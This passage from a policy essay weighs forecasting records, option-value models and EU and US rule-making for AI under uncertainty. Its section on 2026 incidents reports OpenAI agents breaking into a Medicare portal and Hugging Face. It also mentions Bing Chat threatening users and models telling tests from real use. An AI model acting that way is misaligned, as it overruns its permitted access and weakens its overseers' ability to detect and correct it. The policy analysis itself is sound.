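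The direction of the errors could also reverse, as it has before. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. The archive leaves out predictions that came true, so it cannot show how common such errors were, but Simon, Newell and Minsky were leading experts. More recently, researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected most milestones later than those surveyed in 2016 had. Of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had moved later.

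Forecasts of mathematics, programming and task length were all too low, largely because reinforcement learning worked very well on tasks with checkable answers. Since these misses share a main cause, they are closer to one surprise than to many separate ones, which makes them weaker evidence of a lasting bias toward low forecasts than their number suggests. If developers run out of computing power to add to this training, as *METR Time Horizons* expected, forecasts that were raised to correct for these misses will all be too high.

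An official can allow for uncertainty by using the recent trend as a central estimate, with a wide range on both sides, and checking it every few months. Since 2024, this method would have worked better than relying on expert opinion, and it would reveal a slowdown within a few doublings. Uncertainty alone does not justify treating a stall in AI progress as equally likely as progress at the recent pace.

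A more serious objection is that forecasting test scores is not the same as forecasting effects on society. In Todd's results, forecasters underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which is an economic effect, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now. Raising the employment and output forecasts because AI was beating its benchmarks would have made them less accurate. The correction therefore applies only to the kinds of question on which somebody has measured the bias.

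### Which arguments lose support

For skills that a computer can check, the trend of the last two years has been a fairly good guide to the next several months, so the claim that nobody can predict when AI will gain new abilities is now too broad. The arrival date of transformative AI remains uncertain because it depends on judgement, physical work and business decisions, where the forecasting record is short or poor. The amount of harm AI might cause is as hard to predict as ever.

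Arguments for restraint are weaker if they depend on AI progressing more slowly than enthusiasts claim. A legislator who opposed early rules in 2024 because they thought the predictions were hype was relying on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument still stands, because it concerns how slowly people and organisations adopt a technology, and the employment figures are consistent with it so far. Their objection to extinction odds also still stands, because the scoring that improved forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics cannot be done for extinction.

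The forecasting record also somewhat weakens the case for early action. Maximin appeals to people who think officials know nothing about the probabilities, but officials now know quite a lot about some of them. Tokson's estimate of extinction risk depends partly on the chance that somebody will build a system more capable than people in general, and the record makes that part much easier to defend than it was in 2024. The record is not evidence that such a system would drive humans extinct. Advocates of licensing would do better to argue from the trend in particular abilities, such as hacking, than from a general claim of ignorance.

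The trend is most useful to people who want governments to prepare. Winter and Bullock assumed only a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, which would now be hard to dismiss as negligible. But the trend also leaves less time than their plan seems to allow. If the task horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. Models that can now complete a week of skilled work would be able to complete about 32 weeks of it by the time the rules applied.

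## Whether waiting brings knowledge before harm

Officials who cannot forecast the harm from AI might still learn about it by waiting. Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody learns something in the meantime and officials can still change course by then. Advocates of early action and of restraint both rely on this reasoning, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what a government should put off and how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

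### Where option value comes from

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, in studies of land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop or preserve land when nobody yet knows what preservation is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

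Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. A government that develops the land in the first period cannot restore it. One that preserves the land can choose again in the second period, when it knows what each use is worth. The value of being able to choose later is:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

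D and P are the second-period benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term describes officials who learn the benefits before choosing, and the second describes officials who choose based on the averages. The difference is never negative, because officials who know more can always make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher adds that the option has value only if officials learn by waiting, and that what they learn has value only if they have kept the choice open. He also admits that he, like generations of other analysts, ignored this in his own cost-benefit work.

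The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also says that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. It cites few measurements of option value, and they differ greatly. In Costa Rica, researchers found that option value justified keeping more tropical forest, but mattered much less than the price they put on the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the compensation respondents wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

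### Holding back the technology or holding back the rule

In AI policy, "waiting" can mean that a government delays the technology, for instance by keeping a model off the market until somebody has tested it. It can also mean that the government delays regulation and lets companies release the model while officials gather evidence. The argument from option value supports postponing whichever step is harder to undo.

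The OECD describes the same ambiguity in climate policy. People who want to postpone emissions cuts say that scientists will soon know more and that governments can't recover money they have already spent. But warming is also irreversible, and it continues while governments wait.

For AI, option value is a strong argument for testing a model before the public can download it, and a weaker one for holding back a chatbot that the developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Postponing a duty to report accidents has hardly any option value, because the duty is a light burden and a legislature can repeal it, but a licensing agency would be harder to undo.

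### A technology in two periods

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. If it is dangerous, it brings no benefit and causes a single loss of 200. Officials think there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous.

- Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2.
- Holding it back for one period, learning the truth and releasing it only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

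Officials who had to commit themselves today would reject the technology, which is worth 0, so the option value of waiting is 9. More generally, if p is the chance of danger and H is the loss, waiting is better than releasing when:

p > 10 ÷ (10 + H)

With a loss of 200, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 4.8%, so people who put that chance at 5% and at 50% should both wait. If officials notice the harm and stop it at a loss of 20, releasing the technology now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 at a 10% chance of danger, compared with 9 for waiting. Release then remains the better choice until the chance of danger reaches one third. Making the harm ten times smaller therefore raises the threshold for waiting from about 4.8% to 33%, a difference much larger than most disagreements between forecasters.

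In the tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction and superforecasters 0.38%. If those were the odds that this technology is dangerous, then under the formula the experts would hold it back for any loss above about 320, and the superforecasters for any loss above about 2,600, which is 260 times the benefit of one period. Both groups would presumably count human extinction as a larger loss than that. But the formula assumes that waiting one period reveals whether the technology is dangerous, and nobody has proposed a research programme that would settle the question of extinction in a year or two.

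Imperfect research makes waiting less valuable. If officials release whatever passes testing, waiting is worth 5 when tests catch 80% of dangerous technologies and nothing when they catch only 55%.

Sometimes people can learn whether a technology is dangerous only by using it. In that case, officials who hold it back know no more in the second period than in the first, and they reject it. They could instead run a trial for one period at a tenth of full scale, then either release the technology to everybody or drop it. If the harm shows at that scale, a dangerous technology causes a loss of 20 before officials stop it, while a safe one brings a benefit of 1 during the trial and 10 afterwards. The expected value of the trial is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9.

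If the harm appears only at full scale, the trial yields 0.9 on average and officials learn nothing from it. Officials who understand this will not go on to full release, but those who mistake a trial without harm for proof of safety will. They do worse than if they had released the technology at the start, because they run the same risk for fewer benefits.

| First-period choice | What officials learn | Expected value |
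|---|---|---|
| Release to everybody | The truth, too late | −2 |
| Hold back | The truth, from research | 9 |
| Hold back | Nothing, because only use teaches | 0 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale | The truth | 7.9 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale, then drop it | Nothing, because harm appears only at full scale | 0.9 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale, then release to everybody | Nothing, but officials think they have learned | −10.1 |

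All six rows use the same 10% chance of danger and the same loss of 200. If a small trial already reveals the harm, a larger one only adds to the expected loss, so the best trial is the smallest one that reveals it. Nobody can identify that size without some idea of what the harm looks like.

### Why two economic models give different advice

Economists have built larger models of the same problem. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and some sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

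In the model, people learn about the risk as time passes. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year no matter how many sectors use the technology, so each year without one makes it a little less likely that one is coming. One illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assumes it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

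A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that leaves it unable to switch back. The safest sectors go first, and the others follow as confidence grows. In the illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60. The formula implies that with the faster technology, the safest sectors should start after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous should start later than they would with the slower one.

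The faster a technology improves, the more slowly it should be adopted, because faster progress also increases the damage it can do, and because a short delay gives up less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt more quickly. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing them or temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors. They call this ban a sandbox, although it is not a supervised trial.

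*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the rate of adoption, so people learn nothing from a technology that nobody uses. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 40 in each. Officials who could learn nothing should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If a period of full use would reveal whether it is harmful, and they could then withdraw it, they should adopt it at any chance below 40%. At 30%, they expect to lose 2 in the first period and gain 7 in the second.

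The table gives Gans's results on how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period. If officials cannot withdraw the technology, those who would have adopted it without that prospect should hold some of it back, and those who would have rejected it may benefit from adopting a little.

| How officials learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
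| From use | Adopt faster | Slower if they were optimistic, faster if they were pessimistic |
| From research or the passage of time | No change | Slower if they were optimistic, no change if they were pessimistic |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice belongs in the bottom right corner of this table. Gans traces the disagreement to their assumption that learning does not depend on use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave experiments to future work. The two models are therefore compatible, since they fit different harms.

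Researchers can test whether an unreleased model helps a novice make a pathogen, while learning this from use would mean waiting for an attack. For dangers like that, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth. But Gans expects researchers to learn little in the laboratory about harms that depend on how people respond. A generative model might demoralise students by making their exams meaningless, or it might give them a better way to learn, and nobody can tell which from laboratory tests. Gans leaves out catastrophes that would prevent a second period, and concentrates on jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity.

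Neither model matches the actual spread of AI very well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI about three years after ChatGPT appeared. A 40-year adoption path is therefore no longer possible for chatbots, though it may still be possible for later systems, such as agents that run power grids. Gans's policy of learning from use is also less attractive if companies make themselves hard to remove before the harm shows, which is Collingridge's point about control.

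Gans has since argued, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), for small-scale experiments instead of a pause. The one-tenth trial shows when that advice works. Gans also wants governments to fund several different AI designs, so that officials who discover a harm in one can switch to another. With nuclear reactors, military needs fixed the design early, and safer alternatives received little development.

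### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Officials who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts, with nominees from over 30 countries, worked on the 2026 edition of the Bengio report, which recommends no particular policy. Winter and Bullock start from the same dilemma.

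Evidence of harm from AI is slow to arrive for several reasons. Tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Developers know what went wrong while they were building a model, but much of that information stays inside the company. Many of the people AI might hurt are not its customers, so companies have less reason to look for the harm. Delaying a rule helps a government learn only if these obstacles disappear with time, and none of them does.

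The best-known case for waiting until the evidence is stronger comes from seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. They wrote in 2024 that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting a "highly committal policy". They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of older tools. For example, a rule against AI giving advice on pathogens achieves little if a search engine gives the same advice. They also asked for a blueprint that matches policies to future conditions, which resembles the trigger-based approach.

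Option value supports their position on committal rules, because those are hard to undo. In 2025 the group published a revised article in *Science*, arguing that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count simulations and the experience of other industries as evidence, so a government need not wait for people to get hurt before it acts.

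In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a response to the 2024 article among others, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that demands for more evidence can stop anybody from collecting it. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, because some harms are easier to measure than others and companies publish what suits them. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it.

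A good record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that this success encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. They compare some of today's arguments with those of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which called for more research in order to delay regulation. The comparison shows that a call for evidence can be insincere, but not that this one is. Casper and colleagues do point out, however, that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that it did not list.

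Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list fifteen, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. In February 2025, the EU was the only one of the seven jurisdictions they compared that required incident reports.

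In the two-period example, waiting is worth 9 if officials learn the truth and nothing if they do not, so a rule that ensured they learned it would be worth almost a full period's benefits. Registration and incident reports cost far less than that. Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of such rules "practically negligible", since outside audits can expose trade secrets. The rules also help only if officials use the information they collect. But a government that postpones both the substantive rules and the process rules mostly depends on others to tell it what is happening.

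### What the incidents of 2026 taught, and when

The year's incidents are a test of whether warnings come before catastrophe. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The Hugging Face breach in July is the best known. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

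According to the reconstruction in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the agent found a way on 18 June to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. It reached four government systems in all. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

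So far, knowledge has come before the worst harm. The agents broke into real systems but did limited damage, and the public now knows they can do this. The nineteen cases begin the record of smaller events that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. To estimate how often agents misbehave, researchers would also need to know how many times OpenAI ran them, how hard it looked for misbehaviour and what it left out.

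Neither economic model fits the incidents well. A review of training and evaluation runs revealed the breach, so OpenAI was learning from research rather than from its customers, and the research itself did the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can learn about a technology while holding it back, but a ban on release would not have protected the Medicare portal or Hugging Face.

The breaches did little damage, but the order in which they were discovered is less reassuring. The Medicare breach happened in June, but OpenAI discovered it only after the Hugging Face breach in July prompted the company to review its earlier runs. Without the July incident, the June one might have stayed hidden. A breach also leaves traces on someone else's server, while a model that misled its developers about its aims might leave none. A record of small break-ins is therefore little evidence of whether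 developers would notice that danger.

The Australian government then had to wait to hear about it, and Anthony Albanese complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI finds the breach | Mid-August | About 58 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 84 |
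| Services Australia tells the national signals agency | 15 September | 89 |
| Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 96 |

OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the email forward by about three weeks, but it would not have affected the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed. To shorten that period, a rule would have to make developers monitor what their running agents do on other people's systems.

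The government lost time too. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody at Services Australia asked the company a question for 12 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays and worries in Canberra. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds more generally that incident reports lack clear links to measures that would reduce the risk. A duty to report is therefore of limited use unless officials expect the reports and know what to do with them.

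At the recent pace of AI progress, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete nearly doubles in 96 days. With a delay like the Australian one, more than three months of the warning that a trigger gives would also pass before anyone began to write a safeguard.

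## Whether rules get corrected once they are made

A government that learns it guessed wrong about AI still has to change its rules. Opponents of early regulation doubt that it will, as Thierer does when he cites a survey figure on federal regulations that nobody ever updated. Supporters of adaptive regulation think lawmakers can design rules that they will later revise. The EU's AI Act is a good test of both views because legislators have had to rework it twice, once before adopting it and once after.

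### What a sticky rule costs

Suppose a parliament has an AI bill ready for a vote and thinks there is a 40% chance that the bill is a mistake. A good rule would bring a benefit of 10 a year, a bad one would cost 10 a year, and it will take three years to find out which it is. If parliament passes the bill now and it is a mistake, the public bears the cost for those three years and for as long as the correction takes. If parliament waits and the bill was a good one, the public goes without the benefit for the same three years and for as long as it then takes to pass the law. Passing the bill now is the better choice when:

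(1 − q) × b × (w + e) > q × c × (w + r)

Here q is the chance that the rule is a mistake, b is the yearly benefit of a good rule, c is the yearly cost of a bad one, and w is the number of years until people know whether the rule is a mistake. The time needed to enact the rule later is e, and the time needed to correct a mistaken one is r.

If e and r are equal, the delays cancel out and only the odds and the stakes matter. A legislature's slowness is therefore not in itself a reason to hold back, because it will also be slow to pass the rule later. The difficulty of correcting rules is a reason to wait only if correcting a law takes longer than passing one. If passing a law takes three years, the parliament in the example should act now unless it would need more than six years to correct a mistake. If it had prepared, as Winter and Bullock recommend, and could pass the law in one year, that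 limit would fall to three years.

Correction could well be slower, because a rule in force gains defenders, such as the agency that runs it, the auditors who check compliance and the firms that have already paid to comply.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by purpose, placing strict duties on software that screened job applicants but not on spam filters. It had no category for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation. The final law kept the sorting by purpose but added a separate chapter for the developers of general-purpose models.

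Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks the EU could make this change only because it had not yet adopted the Act, much as Reuel and Undheim observed. If the Act had already been in force, even a generous interpretation of "purpose" would not have covered a product without one. However broadly lawmakers draft a law, he writes in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, "technology can break its architecture".

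Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise. The dates support this view, though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that helped shape the new chapter and so has a stake in its success.

| Date | Event | Months since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | The institute and others tell the Commission that the draft has no answer to general-purpose AI | 0 |
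| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council of member states, suggests treating such AI separately | 3 |
| Late 2022 | Member states agree on some duties for its providers, and ChatGPT appears | About 15 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament proposes a tiered regime for foundation models | 22 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final chapter | 28 |
| August 2025 | The duties begin to apply | 48 |
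| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 60 |

Uuk is right that people foresaw the problem, which counts against the claim that regulators can never foresee problems. But every step up to December 2023 took place before the Act became law, so this history doesn't address Schrepel's point about a law already in force. The process in the table was also slow. Even with an early warning and a text still open to changes, the EU took five years to get from the first complaint to a rule it could enforce.

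Uuk's evidence about the period after adoption is more relevant to Schrepel's worry. The Act left the details of the new duties to a code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped draft. The Commission can update the code without amending the Act. The Act also created the AI Office, which now employs more than 125 people. More than twenty companies have signed the code, but Meta declined and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way, so the flexible code rests on binding duties that are much harder to change.

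### What the EU can adjust without a new law

Schrepel has also examined how far the EU's recent laws provide for their own revision, and summarises the results in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). The study covers eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Chips Act for semiconductors. It scores each against 14 criteria in four groups:

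- how regulators monitor the law's effects (three criteria)
- what prompts a revision (three)
- which parts they can change and by what procedure (four)
- who learns from experience and can propose changes (four)

| Feature | The eight laws | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to collect data on effects | About three-quarters have one | Yes, but limited to matters such as police use of live biometric identification |
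| Scheduled reviews | Nearly all, usually every three to five years | Every year for banned and high-risk uses, every four years for most other parts |
| Real-time data from companies | Only the Digital Services Act | No |
| Defined indicators for judging the law | Only the AI Act and the Chips Act | Yes |
| An expert body with a mandate to propose changes | Only the AI Act | Its AI Board can recommend amendments |
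| Power to start a revision | The Commission alone, in all eight | The Commission alone |

The AI Act provides for correction better than most of the others. Article 112, its review clause, lists developments that could justify an amendment, such as technological breakthroughs and new risks to health or fundamental rights. Schrepel objects that the Commission is still free to decide whether any of them warrants a proposed amendment. Annual reviews are also slow for a technology whose abilities can change within weeks.

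The Commission can change some parts of the Act itself, including the list of high-risk uses and the 10^25 computing threshold. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six months. These powers last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. But changing the definition of an AI system requires a new law, as would another redesign like the one in 2023.

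The study measures what the laws allow officials to do, so a review clause that the Commission ignores scores the same as one that leads to reform. The study is therefore good evidence that the EU has poor means of noticing when a law has gone wrong, but weaker evidence about how often the EU fails to correct such laws.

### Adaptation and legal certainty

Schrepel's remedy has four parts. Lawmakers would separate lasting principles from technical rules that officials can change quickly. Companies would report machine-readable data to regulators, continuously where possible. More parties could call for a review, including member states representing at least 35% of the EU's population, and some indicators, such as the number of accidents or the cost of compliance for small firms, would trigger one automatically. Finally, each law would have an expert body to record what had worked, and a board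 would look for conflicts between the laws.

If officials can change a rule at any moment, companies cannot plan and officials can treat them arbitrarily. Schrepel's answer is to make the process predictable even though its results are not. Companies would know in advance when reviews take place, what can trigger one and who decides. This is reasonable for large firms with lawyers to follow the reviews, but small firms would need exemptions or simpler forms.

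Regulators can count accidents and compliance costs, but not the products that nobody built because of a rule. Schrepel suggests comparing countries with different rules, asking investors about projects they dropped, and running regulatory sandboxes. These methods give only partial evidence, so monitoring built into a law will still tend to miss the loss that worries Thierer most.

The AI Act's history also shows the limits of automatic indicators. No plausible measure from 2021, such as accident reports or compliance costs, would have shown that sorting AI by purpose was about to fail. People who had read the draft and knew the technology pointed this out in a public consultation. Letting more people demand a review would probably have helped more than any indicator.

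### The 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
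| Marking AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The amendment also moved the deadline for national sandboxes. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force, but this overlooks the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025.

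Legislators explained in the preamble that the technical standards on how to comply, the national authorities and the arrangements for checking products were all late. They said this had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", and that keeping the original date would have raised costs further. For the literacy duty, they cited companies' experience and data on the burden for smaller firms.

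Supporters of adaptive regulation can call this learning, because officials found that the plan was not working and changed it before it did damage. The change was also fast by EU standards. The amendment was in force six months after the EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposal in January 2026, whereas the original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. In the formula, r was much smaller than e, but the argument from sticky rules depends on the opposite.

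But the officials learned mostly that their first timetable had misjudged how quickly standards bodies and governments would work. Nobody had yet applied the high-risk rules, so there was no evidence on whether those rules prevent harm or block useful products. Moving a date is also the easiest kind of correction, since nobody has to do anything new. Softening the literacy duty is closer to real learning, because companies had lived with the old version for more than a year, though much of the evidence came from companies that had to bear the burden.

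The new bans are the better example of learning about AI itself. Nudification apps had spread since the Act became law, and legislators responded with a specific ban. The preamble refers to the duty in Article 112 to keep the list of banned practices under review. The amendment tightened the Act in one place and loosened it in others, so it does not clearly support either critics who expect rules only to grow or those who expect them only to erode.

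The delay exempts more systems from the rules, because a high-risk system on the market before the new date is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. This now includes every high-risk system launched in the extra 16 months, although AI products change so often that many may not keep the exemption for long. The delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared. Those that had spent money to comply by August 2026 got nothing for it, and all companies now have a reason to put off preparing for the 2027 date.

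The new dates are forecasts as well. Legislators could instead have made the duties begin a set number of months after the standards were ready. That would have avoided guessing when the standards would be ready, but it would also have given the companies that help write them some control over when the law applied. When the Italian economist Mario Draghi called for a pause, Schrepel had warned that delaying a rigid law leaves it just as rigid. The amendment supports this warning in one respect, since it left Article 112 unchanged.

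### Guardrails and leashes

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style*, think the EU's problem is its whole approach. They find that the EU tries to anticipate how AI risks will develop and cover them with comprehensive rules, which leaves little room for adaptive regulation. The United States acts when a specific danger is clearly present, one sector or one state at a time. They think the American approach is stricter in practice because its rules are easier to enforce, and better for learning because states can copy what works elsewhere.

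In the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, researchers compare the EU's rules to guardrails and American rules to leashes, which a government can pull when needed. Their American examples are rules on deepfakes, elections, content labels and individual rights. Trein adds that adjusting the European structure in response to evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of it.

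The 2026 amendment partly supports Trein. The EU postponed duties quickly and did not offer a redesign of the high-risk rules. But the amendment also added bans, so the EU can do more than loosen its rules. The university's announcement overstates the change by saying that a 2026 law has replaced the AI Act.

The argument for letting American states experiment with rules applies only while federal law allows them to keep making rules, so a broad preemption clause would end the experiment. The argument is also much stronger for harms that occur as many small incidents, such as deepfakes, than for sudden catastrophes.

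The laws also don't divide neatly into leashes and guardrails. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses "leash" to mean management-based regulation, in which a government requires companies to identify and manage their own risks. By that definition, the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which require developers to evaluate their models and report serious incidents, are also leashes.

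### Fast changes in Washington

US federal policy on frontier models has changed faster than European law. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on its first day in office, in January 2025. By May 2026 it had drafted its own order, which would have given the government access to new models for 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that he cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* adds that industry figures had objected to the draft.

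Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as covered frontier models. Their developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. An article on Mondaq attributes the administration's change of course to the arrival of new frontier models, so the change was at least partly a response to evidence.

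The next step came on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. It contained no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

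- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies were due to meet their first deadlines about three months after signing. In Europe, 32 months passed between the agreement on general-purpose models and the Commission gaining the power to enforce it. The Americans could move quickly because the accord is not legally binding. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company that misses a date faces no penalty, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise to hire an auditor is therefore easy to keep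 and gives little indication of what anyone will do with the audit.

Calling the arrangement voluntary may understate the pressure on the companies, since few of them want to refuse a White House that can also impose export controls. But that pressure depends on who is president. One administration can tighten such an arrangement in three months, and another can drop it in a day, as happened to Biden's order.

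Speed also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a change is a correction. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The agency could raise the threshold next month because it found the old one too strict or because a company complained, and the public could not tell which. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standard, with the final decision left to the government. That would slow the process somewhat, but it would leave a record of why the threshold changed.

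### A rule that events overtook

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 because record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of music. The Act required digital audio recorders to contain a system that blocked copies of copies. Makers of recorders and blank media had to pay royalties, and in return consumers got protection from lawsuits over private copying.

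The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered digital recorders whose main purpose was to copy music for private use, which left out the personal computer. When the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, went on sale in 1998, the record industry sued its maker. A federal appeals court ruled in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999) that the Rio fell outside the Act because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. The Act did cover digital tape recorders, but few consumers bought them. Congress never extended it to computers or MP3 players, even as MP3 players were changing how people listened to music.

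The Act supports the fear that lawmakers will guess wrong and fail to correct the guess. It is much weaker evidence that a wrong guess does great damage, because the technology bypassed the Act. The AI Act would have been in a similar position if the EU had adopted the 2021 draft at once. The main harm would have been the false impression that the law had dealt with AI.

A precise definition also gave computer makers the certainty that companies ask regulators for. A vaguer one might have covered the Rio, but nobody in 1992 could have been sure what else it covered. Lawmakers cannot write a rule that companies can rely on and that also covers any new invention, which is why Schrepel puts so much weight on the procedure for changing rules.

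### What would show whether rules ossify

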